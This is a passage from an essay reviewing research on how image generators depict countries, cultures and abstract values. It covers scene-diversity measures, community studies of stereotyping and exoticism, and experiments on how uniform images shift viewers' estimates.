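Image generators should draw different countries differently. Someone who asks for "a lawyer in Finland" has named the country for a reason, and an office that could be anywhere would be a poor answer. Urman and colleagues accept this, so they treat markedness as a description, not a fault. *SoS* makes a similar point about language. An image of the president's house might reasonably change with the language of the prompt, but an image of a medieval knight should not.

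It therefore matters which details a system adds and how often. A useful detail is related to the subject. Fondue makes sense in a picture of a Swiss dinner but not in one of a Swiss courtroom. WORLDVIEW's spread measure can detect unrelated details across hundreds of prompts, because a word that appears regardless of the subject is probably there only to signal the country, but it can't show whether the detail is out of place in any single picture.

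Alsudais's test of impractical clothes works on single pictures. Few people play football in long robes, so if a picture shows players wearing them, the clothes reflect the nationality rather than the activity. But the test misses stereotypes in which the clothes are practical. A picture of a Saudi man wearing a thobe in a coffee shop passes, and should, because many Saudi men wear one every day. If every man in every picture of a Saudi coffee shop wore one, the set would be too narrow even though each picture was plausible.

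To tell whether a rewriter exaggerates a national symbol, we need outside figures on how common that symbol really is, like the population shares that Dehdashtian and colleagues used. Snow covers much of Finland for months, so a fair set of Finnish street scenes would include plenty of it. WORLDVIEW compares places with one another, not with weather records or clothing surveys, so it can show that a rewriter associates Finland with snow but not how much the rewriter exaggerates the snow.

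Some national details would pass all of these tests, such as the language on an office door, the design of a road sign or the shape of a wall socket. They are mostly missing from WORLDVIEW's lists of distinctive words, although one of the lists for Taiwan includes "MRT", the name of the Taipei metro. GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter specified no text in its prompts for the Finnish lawyer and for a party in Ukraine, which ruled out a Finnish nameplate or a Ukrainian banner. Those prompts used snow and a flag motif to indicate Finland, and embroidered shirts and yellow and blue ribbons to indicate Ukraine.

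## How generators draw success, freedom and other values

Ideas such as success have no real population to compare the images with, so researchers count the different scenes a generator draws for each idea. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did this for 70 human values, and its results resemble the stereotyped images of Mexicans in sombreros that Rest of World reported.

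### From 28,000 pictures to 121 scenes

The researchers took most of the values they tested from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts 56 values into ten groups such as achievement, hedonism and benevolence. They added some closely related values, such as "generous". Each value had a positive and a negative prompt, for example "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image each generated 50 pictures per prompt, for 140 prompts.

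A vision model then answered five questions about every picture: who is in it, what they are wearing or carrying, what objects are around them, where they are and what they are doing. The answers for one picture might be an adult man, a suit and tie, a desk and laptop, an office, and sitting. Another model turned these answers into numbers, and a program grouped the pictures with the most similar answers. The program didn't take into account which generator or prompt had produced a picture, so pictures for "successful" and "ambitious" could end up in the same group.

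This produced 121 groups, each a recurring scene that the researchers call a visual prototype. A language model named each scene and gave it a broader label, called a situation. For example, a suited man at a desk and a suited woman at a desk could be two scenes in the same situation, "office work". The 121 scenes covered 56 situations.

The researchers checked 100 of the descriptions by hand and found 83 suitably detailed and 17 correct but vague, such as "outdoors" for a street. The number of scenes is less reliable because it depends on how finely the program divides the pictures. A finer division would raise the breadth of any value whose scenes it split. Comparisons between generators are more reliable, since the ranking of generators and values by breadth hardly changed when the researchers replaced the vision model with two others.

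### How breadth works

A simple count of scenes would make a generator look varied if it drew an office 41 times and nine other things once each. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues use a measure that gives rare scenes little weight:

breadth = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of all scenes)

If 80% of the pictures show one scene and 20% show another, the squared shares are 0.64 and 0.04, and the breadth is 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5. The generator that drew 41 offices and nine other scenes once each also has a breadth of about 1.5, whereas ten equally common scenes would have a breadth of 10. For 50 pictures, breadth ranges from 1, when all show the same scene, to 50, when each shows a different one.

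The sum of the squared shares is also the chance that two pictures drawn at random from the set, with the first put back before the second draw, show the same scene. At a breadth of 5, that chance is one in five.

### The man at the desk

Positive prompts had an average breadth of 4.69 for scenes and 3.50 for situations. Half of the sets had a breadth below 3.9 for scenes. Negative prompts had slightly higher averages, at 5.37 for scenes and 3.86 for situations.

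| Model | Average breadth in scenes, positive prompts | Breadth for "a successful person", in scenes | The same, in situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 3.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.48 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 4.14 | 4.55 | 2.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.64 | 6.72 | 5.08 |

Across all four models, 62.8% of the pictures of a successful person showed a man in a suit sitting at an office desk. FLUX.2 drew this scene all 50 times, though the faces and desks may have differed.

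The guidance settings do not explain why Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the greatest breadth. It ran with a guidance setting of 4.5, while FLUX.2 ran without explicit guidance and was much narrower. Developers can train a model to imitate guided pictures, so guidance could still have contributed indirectly to the difference.

Other values also had a favourite scene. The shares in this table are averages over the four models.

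| Prompt | Most common scene | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An adventurous person | A man hiking on a mountain with a backpack | 68% |
| A person at peace with themselves | A man meditating on a mountain | 67% |
| A wise person | An elderly man reading in a library | 63% |
| A just person | A man in armour with a sword, fighting in a city | 61% |
| A devout person | A man in a robe praying in a church | 59% |
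| A wealthy person | A man in a suit reading in a library | 52% |

These shares are approximate. They come from the paper's appendix, which sometimes differs from its main text. The most common scene for pleasure has a share of 40% in the appendix but 28% in the main text.

The generators also drew the same few scenes for several values. The suited man at his desk was the most common scene for capable, intelligent, obedient, law-abiding and even healthy people. The hiker with a backpack stood for daring and curious people as well as adventurous ones.

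The people were as uniform as the places. Men appeared in 81% of the pictures of success and 87% of those of creativity, while women were more common in pictures of freedom, pleasure and enjoying life. The three most common scenes made up 58% of the pictures of pleasure: a woman in swimwear on a beach, a woman lounging in a silk robe with wine, and a woman drinking a cocktail by the beach. Dancing, sport and street festivals, which cost much less, were largely missing. Children almost never appeared on their own, so the pictures showed little of what success means to a child.

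Prompts for negative ideas often produced scenes of disaster. One recurring scene for "an unsuccessful person" showed a man walking through a ruined city. About a fifth of the pictures for this prompt included signs of severe hardship, such as rubble or torn clothes, though most people who would call themselves unsuccessful presumably live in ordinary flats and have jobs they don't like.

### Whether the word "person" causes the solitude

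In 89% of the pictures from positive prompts, the person was alone. Even for benevolence, the group of values that includes helpfulness and loyalty, 63% showed someone alone. A few values were exceptions, such as caring, where 92% of the pictures showed at least two people.

The prompts asked for "a person", so many solitary figures were to be expected. To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers also tried prompts such as "a group of successful people" and "an image representing success". The second wording, which mentions no person, reduced the share of images showing a solitary figure from 90.4% to 78.4%, but it only raised the share showing groups from 6.7% to 7.7%.

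The word "person" accounts for some of the solitude but not most of it. The wording had much less effect on where people were, what they were doing and how rich or formal they looked. Only 3 of the 14 comparisons on these points showed a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers compared how often broad categories such as "institutional setting" appeared, not how many kinds of scene the generators drew. A generator could draw more kinds of scene for "an image representing success" without changing the balance of these categories.

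### What people think of instead

To judge whether a breadth of 3.5 situations is low, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues compared it with examples that people had written for an earlier psychology study, *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). Participants in Britain and India had listed typical situations in which a value was important to them, and described who was there and what they did. De Rosa Palmini's team grouped these answers into situations and repeatedly drew samples of 50, to match the 50 pictures per prompt.

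| Value | Breadth of people's examples | Average breadth of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 19.26 | 3.08 |
| Daring | 17.13 | 2.98 |
| Success | 16.29 | 2.38 |
| Pleasure | 11.03 | 3.33 |
| A varied life | 10.59 | 6.23 |
| Average of all 21 values | 15.20 | 3.46 |

People's most common examples of success included athletic training (12%), exams (8%) and career advancement (5%). Office work made up 70% of the models' pictures of success. The models' average was lower than the human figure for all 21 values.

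The comparison is approximate, and most of its flaws make people look more varied than a fair test would. Hanel and colleagues asked each participant for at least two or three situations per value and allowed up to seven, so someone who had already written "passing an exam" would naturally write something else next. The generators received a new request each time, so their earlier images did not make repetition less likely. Hanel and colleagues also chose values that they expected to produce varied examples.

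The questions also differed, since participants were asked about situations in which success is important, such as an exam, while the generators were asked for a picture of a successful person. The mismatch is worse for freedom, because the closest prompt on the generators' list was "a free-spirited person", which describes a temperament. The participants were mostly students, and Hanel and colleagues found many of the Indian answers hard to interpret.

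People also have stock answers. For ambition, 28 of the 34 British participants mentioned work, and for pleasure, 25 of 37 mentioned spending time with friends. A fairer test would ask 50 people to describe the first picture that came to mind for "a successful person". The gap between people and generators would probably shrink, perhaps by a lot, but it seems unlikely to disappear for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, because that would require all 50 people to think of office work.

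### The case for familiar signs

Conventional pictures of abstract ideas are useful because viewers can recognize what they mean. A woman asleep on a sofa after the night shift that paid off her mortgage might be a truthful picture of success, but a viewer would see only a tired woman. Painters showed justice as a woman with scales and a sword because viewers had learned what these objects meant. Stock photographers and advertisers have the same problem, and less of the viewer's time. On this view, a generator that draws success as a suit and a corner office works as it should, and a more original picture would fail to convey the idea.

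In his essay *Rhetoric of the Image*, collected in *Image/Music/Text* (1977), the French critic Roland Barthes explained how such signs work by analysing an advertisement for Panzani pasta. It shows packets of pasta, a tin, tomatoes, onions and peppers spilling from a string bag. The tomato, the pepper and the poster's yellow, green and red together signify what Barthes calls "Italianicity". The half-open bag is a separate sign that suggests a return from the market, and with it freshness and home cooking.

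Barthes describes the knowledge needed to read the first sign as specifically French, because it comes from familiarity with tourist stereotypes. He thought an Italian would hardly notice that the tomatoes and peppers looked Italian. His essay therefore supports the idea that pictures need familiar signs, but it also shows that signs are familiar only to particular people. The advertisement was aimed at French shoppers, whereas a generator has users all over the world, so requiring recognisable pictures does not settle whose stereotypes it should use.

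A recent test gives some support to the case for familiar signs. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) asked six models for three pictures of each of 150 Chinese abstract concepts, such as loyalty and freedom. The prompt contained only the concept and an instruction not to include any text. The researchers used dictionary definitions to write questions about what a picture of each concept should convey. One question for loyalty was whether somebody shows lasting support for another person, which a picture could show in many ways. An AI judge answered the questions, and a picture passed if it scored at least 0.6 out of 1.

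In a second test, a different AI judge saw a picture and two related words, such as "belief" and "faith", and chose the one that fitted better. Guessing would be right half the time. The table also includes the average difference between pictures of the same concept, where 0 means they are identical.

| Model | Pictures that passed | Average difference between pictures | Correct choices between related words |
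|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 0.173 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 79.6% | 0.246 | 83.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 0.228 | 76.1% |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 0.274 | 83.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 0.297 | 90.6% |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 0.286 | 72.8% |

Of the six models, GPT-Image-2 conveyed concepts best and varied its images least. It repeatedly drew freedom as a bird in flight and marriage as wedding rings and hearts. Models that conveyed concepts better tended to produce less varied images (correlation −0.89), which fits the view that familiar symbols help convey a concept.

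Part of this correlation probably comes from failures. A model that can't depict loyalty can produce many different failed pictures, which count as variety. When Wang and colleagues kept only the concepts for which a model had at least two passing pictures, the average difference fell from 0.251 to 0.226. The trade-off also doesn't always hold. Gemini's pictures varied more than those of Qwen-Image-2.0 and passed much more often.

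Sameness gives no advantage in the second test. GPT-Image-2's pictures were no easier to tell apart by meaning than those of Gemini or GLM-Image, which varied much more. For "oath" and "promise", the judge did slightly worse than chance across all six models, because raised hands, handshakes and contracts show a commitment but can stand for either word.

These results may be unreliable. Qwen-Image nearly always failed the first test but did best on the second, so at least one of the tests must be measuring something other than recognisability. The first AI judge's scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.36), while the human raters' scores correlated at 0.62 with each other. Qwen-Image produced some of the least varied images in the value study but the most varied here, so a model's apparent variety depends heavily on the prompts and the measure.

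### Recognising a famous picture without copying it

Some prompts call for one particular image. The title "The Dark Side of the Moon" typically produces a prism and a rainbow, as on the cover of Pink Floyd's 1973 album, even though the words describe a moon. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) uses such titles to distinguish whether a picture brings a famous work to mind from how much of that work it copies.

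They gave five models the titles of 767 well-known paintings, albums, films and other works, and generated ten pictures per title. A picture counted as recognised if its similarity score with the original was above 0.7. For films and series, which have no single original image, the researchers used a set of pictures from the web. To measure copying, they cut each recognised picture into 16 squares and counted how many closely matched some part of the original. They then combined the two:

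score = share of pictures recognised × (1 − share of squares copied)

If 60% of the pictures are recognisable and a quarter of their squares are copied, the score is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. To score highly, a model must evoke the work reliably with little copying. The measures agreed fairly well with 300 people who rated 1,000 pairs of pictures. The recognition measure matched the majority's verdict 91% of the time, and the copying measure had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings.

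For paintings, album covers and photographs, Google's Imagen 4 produced recognisable pictures 62% of the time and copied 28% of the squares in them. Stable Diffusion 3 was recognisable less often (54%) but copied only 17%, so the two models had almost the same score. Recognition and copying tended to rise together, but only loosely, and even among the works that the models evoked most reliably, some pictures were close copies and others were largely new.

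Only 12 to 27% of recognised works, depending on the model and the type of work, scored above 0.8. This is a demanding standard, because the work must be recognisable in more than 80% of the model's pictures, and those pictures must copy very little. Still, the results show that models usually fail to combine reliable recognition with a fresh picture.

When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic replaced a word in an artwork's title with a synonym, such as "The Shriek" for "The Scream", the models evoked the work less often. When the work was still recognisable, the pictures copied less of it.

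The case for producing similar images is strongest for a famous painting, because viewers know one specific image and expect to see it. Success has no original image, so if a model can sometimes evoke *The Scream* without copying it, it should have much more freedom in depicting success. However, the study measured how far the ten pictures were from the original, not how much they differed from each other, so it provides no direct evidence about how varied a model's pictures are.

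### One conventional picture and fifty

Breadth is measured across a set of pictures, so a generator can vary its scenes while keeping each picture recognisable. Suppose viewers would accept ten scenes as success, including a graduation, a runner crossing the finish line and a shop's opening day. A generator that drew each scene five times would have a breadth of 10, and all 50 pictures would be recognisable. The need for familiar signs rules out obscure scenes, but it requires 50 similar pictures only if just one scene is familiar enough.

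People seem to recognize most values in more than one scene. In a second study, Hanel and colleagues gave people in Brazil and Britain short written examples of values and asked which of six values each one promoted. They counted an example as matched if participants chose the intended value significantly more often than any other answer. Brazilian participants matched 94 of 138 varied examples, and British participants matched 110 of 137. For success, participants in both countries matched five of the six examples.

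Pictures may be harder to recognise than sentences, and choosing from six options makes the task easier. Participants in different countries also matched some examples to different values. Most British participants matched travelling to freedom, while most Brazilians matched it to pleasure. But the results suggest that people understand many more examples of a value than the one or two they would think of first.

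Ordinary pictures on the web also suggest that how much a word's pictures resemble each other doesn't determine how clearly they convey it. In *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024) collected pictures for about 500 abstract and 500 concrete nouns from the Bing search engine and the photo site Flickr. In their examples, the pictures for "accountability" look very different from each other, yet each is strongly associated with the word. Those for "allegiance" look much alike but convey little about it.

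Generators also repeat details that don't help make an idea recognisable. A woman at an office desk signals success as clearly as a man does, but four in five pictures of success showed men. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) describes current models as often producing homogeneous pictures. It tests variety with prompts as plain as "An image of an apple", for which the colour could vary between red and green without making the apple harder to recognise. The loops of drawing and describing also settled on lighthouses and palaces after the original idea had been lost, so those details could no longer have been helping to make it recognisable.

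The man at the desk isn't a very good sign of success. If the same scene is the most common one for capable, obedient, law-abiding and healthy people, a viewer who hadn't seen the prompt would struggle to tell which of these it represented. The most direct test of this argument would be to show people the pictures and ask them to guess the value, which De Rosa Palmini and colleagues did not do.

A small advantage in clarity can lead a generator to draw the same scene every time. Suppose 90% of viewers recognise an office as success and 85% recognise a graduation. A generator that always chose the clearer scene would draw only offices, and training a model on scores for single pictures might have a similar effect. This sameness could be defended on the grounds that each user makes a separate request and should get the clearest picture. But with these invented numbers, drawing each scene half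 the time would double the breadth from one scene to two and reduce recognition only from 90% to 87.5%.

A picture also has to convey less by itself when words accompany it. A pictogram alone on a door needs the most familiar sign available. But in Barthes's advertisement, the name Panzani already sounded Italian to French readers, so the tomatoes and peppers repeated what the words had suggested. Likewise, few readers would be confused if a picture under a headline about success showed a graduation or a new bakery.

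## What people miss in pictures of their own culture

A breadth score measures how often a generator repeats itself, but not whether people mind what it leaves out. Unlike success or freedom, a country has people who belong to it. Since 2023, several research teams have shown people generated pictures of their own culture and asked what the pictures got wrong.

### Three studies of early generators

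Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, worked with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Each person attended two group discussions with others from their country. Between the sessions, the researchers turned the participants' suggestions into 120 prompts, such as "People spending their day in Peshawar", and ran each on two of four generators, all now obsolete. Participants then discussed four pictures per prompt.

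They had three kinds of complaints. Some pictures failed to show what the prompt named. For example, the generators imitated Monet and Picasso recognisably, but not the Bangladeshi painter Zainul Abedin. Others showed a dominant culture in place of the one requested, such as Hindi text for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours Bengali. The rest relied on clichés.

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) focused on India in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*. They put 25 people from different regions into five focus groups and ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 in front of them, so a participant who disliked a result could suggest another prompt and see whether it helped.

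Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, began by giving 133 online workers the same 50 Stable Diffusion pictures of "a person" and asking each worker to choose 20 and rank them by how well they matched expectations. The researchers then used similarity scores to measure how typical each picture was of the 50. The third most typical picture came last in 39 people's rankings, while the workers' favourite was only the 40th most typical. The researchers read this as a large gap between what users expect and what the generator produces. But even the favourite reached the top three places in only 19 of the 133 rankings, so the workers also disagreed considerably with each other.

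The 14 interviews in the same study are more informative. Users of Stable Diffusion looked at 50 pictures for each of two prompts describing their own nationality or gender. A Venezuelan woman said the women in her set all had the same nose. The safety filter had also blacked out eight of the 50 as too sexual, and she was too angry to talk for several minutes.

### What the pictures left out

When the Indian focus groups asked for "festivals of India", Stable Diffusion drew garlands, bright colours and forehead marks, all typical of Hindu festivals. Nothing looked Muslim, Christian, Buddhist or Sikh, and a participant from Kerala, in the far south, saw no festival that people celebrate there. Participants expected the four pictures of "Indian breakfast" to show meals from different regions, but each plate mixed dishes from several. Each plate also seemed to include a fried egg, which offended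 a vegetarian from Gujarat.

The same groups tested class by asking for an Indian woman from South Bombay, one of the richest districts in the country. The result looked much like the pictures for "Indian woman", which one participant had described as "village women". Stable Diffusion showed both a "rich Indian family" and a "middle-class Indian family" with fine sarees and large gold ornaments, so the ordinary middle class was still missing.

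Modern city life was missing as well. For Pakistani cities, the generators in Qadri and colleagues' study drew old-fashioned open markets and none of the upscale shopping areas that a participant knew. An Indian city-dweller in the interview study thought it made sense to see mostly rural people, since most Indians are rural, but he had hoped for one or two people like himself in 50 pictures. Roughly a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so a proportional set would have had about 17 city-dwellers.

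The generators did worse with minorities inside a country. Pictures of daily life among Dalits, who rank lowest in India's caste hierarchy, showed dirt and hardship but none of their songs or dances. When the prompt described a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the result looked to a Dalit academic like an upper-caste celebration.

An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh told Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan that none of the 50 pictures of Bangladeshi women looked like her. Showing groups in proportion to their population would not solve this for very small groups. If a group makes up 1% of a country, about 60% of sets of 50 proportionally generated pictures would include nobody from it. A developer who wants such groups to appear has to show them more often than their share of the population, or rely on users to name them.

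Pictures can also miss how a country has changed. A Canadian man of Asian descent said that Canada had long since stopped being a country of "tall white guys with beards", but his pictures still showed those men. An Egyptian woman complained that Stable Diffusion showed her country "only in Pharaoh terms". Outdated details can also be recent. A Chinese woman noticed people in face masks, which she attributed to the Covid pandemic.

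### Exoticism

Some of the pictures that people disliked were festive rather than insulting. Stable Diffusion's "Indian market" was full of pink, orange and neon blue, and participants who found the stalls plausible still thought the scene was far too colourful. Its "Indian couple" seemed to be wearing wedding clothes instead of everyday ones.

Ghosh and colleagues call this exoticism, which they define as overrepresenting particular features of a culture, often at the expense of accurate details. Exoticism makes a group look strange and far away, rather than poor, dangerous or backward as a negative stereotype does. It can do this with beautiful clothes and jewellery, so an admiring outsider may see nothing wrong with the picture.

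The two overlap in practice, and the researchers also count the images of poor-looking women in South Bombay as exoticism. In all their examples, the feature persisted despite attempts to remove it. Participants who asked for Indian women in suits got women in sarees every time.

Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, distinguish exoticism from ordinary stereotyping by this persistence, which is close to what Jha and colleagues call stereotypical pull. To measure it, they used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of people from 16 countries cooking, hiking, working and doing other everyday things, with 25 pictures per prompt. They then scored how similar these were to plain pictures of a person from the same country. The score should be low if clothes and surroundings change to suit the activity.

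The score averaged 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. It was highest for Papua New Guinea, at 0.88. The images showed Papua New Guineans shirtless and in face paint whatever they were doing, and Egyptians in the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, even on aeroplanes.

As with Ghosh and Caliskan's scores, CLIP may exaggerate how alike people from some countries look. The researchers argue that CLIP adds no bias because Stable Diffusion uses it too, but this doesn't follow. Still, the gap is probably too large for CLIP to explain fully, and the researchers also found the repeated costumes when they looked at the images themselves.

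Exoticism also appears in pictures of people from richer countries. Stable Diffusion drew baseball caps when prompted for Americans wearing caps, but feathered headgear when prompted for Indigenous Americans wearing caps.

### Counting the failures

Interviews and focus groups can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is. A study presented in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, tested three early models on 752 foods, garments, buildings and other cultural objects from 30 countries. Trained raters compared the generated pictures with real photographs. Depending on the model, 44% to 57% of the objects scored below the midpoint of a five-point scale. Many of these failures were plain errors. One model drew a business suit instead of a Tang suit, a Chinese jacket. Models also added national emblems to things that don't normally have them, as in 47 of one model's 50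 pictures of Canadian clothing.

Photographs can settle what a Tang suit looks like, but they are less help with things that people from a country expect without being told, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CulturalFrames*, asked people from Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa about such expectations. A language model used a guide to national customs to write prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates, and local people removed the bad ones. Four generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Imagen 3, made 3,637 pictures from the remaining 983 prompts. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture.

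In 44% of the ratings, the picture got less than full marks for matching the prompt. Raters then said whether the mismatch was with something stated in the prompt, something only implied, or both.

| What the picture got wrong | Share of the ratings below full marks | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Only something stated | 50% | 22% |
| Only something implied | 31% | 14% |
| Both | 18% | 8% |

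The paper's abstract gives failure rates of 68% for stated expectations and 49% for implied ones, but these are shares of the 44%. Raters reported a failure on something stated in about 30% of all ratings and on something implied in about 22%. Many of these failures were only partial.

Raters flagged stereotypes in 10 to 16% of the pictures, depending on the model. This seems low beside Midjourney's 99 sombreros, but each generator made only one picture per prompt. Raters couldn't see a pattern repeat, and a stereotype is easier to excuse when it appears once. Stereotypes were only weakly linked to a picture's overall score, which depended much more on how well the picture matched the prompt.

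### Symbols that people want

Most comments from raters in Japan and Iran were about things the prompt had only implied, such as a missing ritual, traditional clothing or a local setting. Raters in Europe and South America had trouble finding anything in the pictures that identified their country. These raters wanted more signs of their country, while the Indian focus groups wanted fewer.

The prompts explain part of the difference. Nayak and colleagues took their prompts from a guide to customs, so many described occasions on which people do follow tradition. Pakistani participants in Qadri and colleagues' study likewise objected when every picture of Muslim women showed a veil or headscarf, but not when the pictures showed a religious festival such as Eid.

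For the 2026 study *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, researchers asked members of Indian communities which visual features a picture of a well-known object must include to be acceptable and respectful. A list of required features makes sense for an object or a ceremony, but not for a person. A picture of a Hindu wedding may well be wrong if it leaves out the fire, but a picture of a Hindu can be accurate without a tilak, since Hindus often don't wear one day to day.

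People from the same country can also want opposite things. One Pakistani participant was disappointed that Peshawar appeared as a dusty street with a few rickshaws, without its frescoes and old woodwork. Another thought pictures of Pakistani cities showed too much that was old and not enough that was modern. A varied set of pictures could satisfy both of them, which a single picture would be unlikely to do.

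Whether people notice a loss depends on who they are. The Dalit academic described clichés about Dalits that other Indian participants did not mention, and Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained more than Indians did that "South Asian" pictures looked Indian. The evaluators in *Back to the Communities* also disagreed, both within and between communities.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that no fixed standard can decide whether a culture has been represented well. They held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, and deliberately let them define "good" and "representation". The researchers borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a description of someone closing one eye is accurate but misses that the person is winking. Similarly, a street in Peshawar may really be dusty,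 but a resident can still see from a picture of it that outsiders think of the city as poor. The researchers also consider counts useful, as long as nobody treats them as the whole answer.

None of these groups can speak for a nation. Nearly half of the participants in the 2023 South Asian study were academic researchers, and all of them spoke English. The researchers acknowledge that the group may mostly reflect the urban upper class, the class most likely to notice that upscale shops are missing. The Indian focus groups, which complained that the pictures neglected Muslims and the Northeast, included no Muslims and only one person from the Northeast. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed at most two people per country and say that the interviewees' comments should not stand for a whole culture. *CulturalFrames* recruited at least 25 raters per country, but the raters' agreement on how well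 pictures matched prompts was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some people are wary of generators getting better at drawing their culture. When the generators failed to produce a print in the style of kalamkari, a traditional Indian textile art, one Indian participant argued that fixing the problem could push the people who make traditional art further into obscurity, because their work would be easy to copy. A Pakistani participant wondered whether it might be better to opt out, because so much media already exists that the results will never be representative.

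## What stereotyped images do to viewers' beliefs

Someone who has never been to Peshawar might see a generated picture of it and think that the whole city is a dusty street with a few rickshaws, while a resident can see what the picture leaves out. Many objections to stereotyped pictures depend on this worry. The experimental evidence is more mixed than Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* suggests when it says that seeing biased images tends to strengthen people's stereotypes.

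The studies also measure different things. An immediate estimate is a number someone gives just after seeing the pictures, such as the share of Mexicans who wear sombreros. An implicit association is a mental link that shows up in reaction times, whether or not the person would agree with it. A lasting belief is what the person still thinks days or months later. Pictures could change one of these without changing the others.

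### Estimates after six pictures

AlDahoul and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to nationality. They first used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,000 pictures of each of six racial groups and scored how similar the faces within each group were. The Middle Eastern faces were the most alike and the White faces the least. The researchers then tested whether seeing such uniform pictures changes what people believe about a group.

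The researchers preregistered all four of their studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. The participants were native English speakers living in the United States. Each saw six generated pictures, answered a few questions about each one and then gave one overall estimate. Some saw a uniform set from the ordinary generator, and others saw a more varied set from versions the researchers had retrained.

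| Subject | Uniform set | Varied set | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | Share in the US who are White |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women | Share in the US who are men |
| Middle Eastern men | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair | Share who have beards |
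| Middle Eastern women | Six women with covered heads | Three with covered heads and three without | Share who cover their heads |

For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. Compared with them, participants who saw uniform sets gave higher estimates for beards, head coverings and men in the professions. Participants who saw varied sets gave lower estimates for all four questions. The 2024 preprint shows the estimates as box plots and lists no averages, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

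Seeing pictures of six White chefs, dietitians or journalists did not significantly raise participants' estimates of how many people in those jobs are White. Perhaps the participants, who were American, already assumed that most were, so the pictures gave them little new information. This guess doesn't explain why seeing six male accountants did raise estimates of how many accountants are men, since Americans presumably have ideas about accountants too.

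The uniform sets for gender were realistic examples of the generator's output. It drew women in about 9% of its pictures of accountants, so a user who made six pictures would get six men about 56% of the time. For tailors, the chance of six men is about 97%. But it drew White people in 61% of its pictures of chefs, so a user would get six White chefs only about 5% of the time.

The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference, and AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the content of the pictures drives the effect, whatever their source. This conclusion is sensible but has two limits. If each group had 135 people, like the groups that saw no pictures, the comparison would probably have missed any difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. Also, both labels imply that the face is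 made up. An artist's drawing of a bearded man is no better evidence about real men than a generated picture, so a careful viewer would have had no reason to treat the two differently. The study didn't include a group who believed the pictures were photographs of real people.

### What six pictures should change

Ordinary reasoning, as well as prejudice, could explain why someone who sees six pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men then gives a higher estimate of how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Suppose someone has met ten Middle Eastern men, six of them with beards, and so estimates that 60% have beards. Counting the six men in the pictures brings the total to 12 out of 16, or 75%. For someone who has met 100 Middle Eastern men, 60 of them with beards, the estimate should rise only to 66 out of 106, or 62%. The same pictures should therefore have a large effect on people who know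 little about a group and almost none on people who know it well.

If that is what happens, generated pictures should change beliefs about distant countries the most. For example, an American may have met many accountants but no Nigerians. AlDahoul and colleagues' results neither confirm nor rule this out, because the preprint doesn't compare participants who knew the Middle East well with those who didn't.

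The calculation only makes sense if the pictures are like a random sample of real men, and they aren't. The generator draws nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, so a viewer who knew this would learn nothing from six more such pictures and would keep their estimate at 60%. Participants who raised their estimates were therefore mistaken, but perhaps only in trusting the pictures.

Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number or example they have just come across, even an irrelevant one. The procedure may have encouraged this, because participants had to describe each man's facial hair before estimating how many men have beards. Those shown the uniform set had therefore just noted a beard six times. Some participants may also have guessed what the study was about. Asking for the estimate the next day, without the pictures in view, would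 help to show whether the pictures had changed participants' beliefs or only influenced their answers briefly.

AlDahoul and colleagues count a lower estimate as less biased, but they don't compare any of the estimates with the real figure. The real share of women who cover their heads varies greatly across the region, for example between Saudi Arabia and Lebanon. If 70% of Middle Eastern women covered their heads, a varied set of pictures in which half do would pull an accurate viewer's estimate down towards 50%, making that viewer less stereotyped but also less accurate.

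### Pictures of physicists and a test of reaction times

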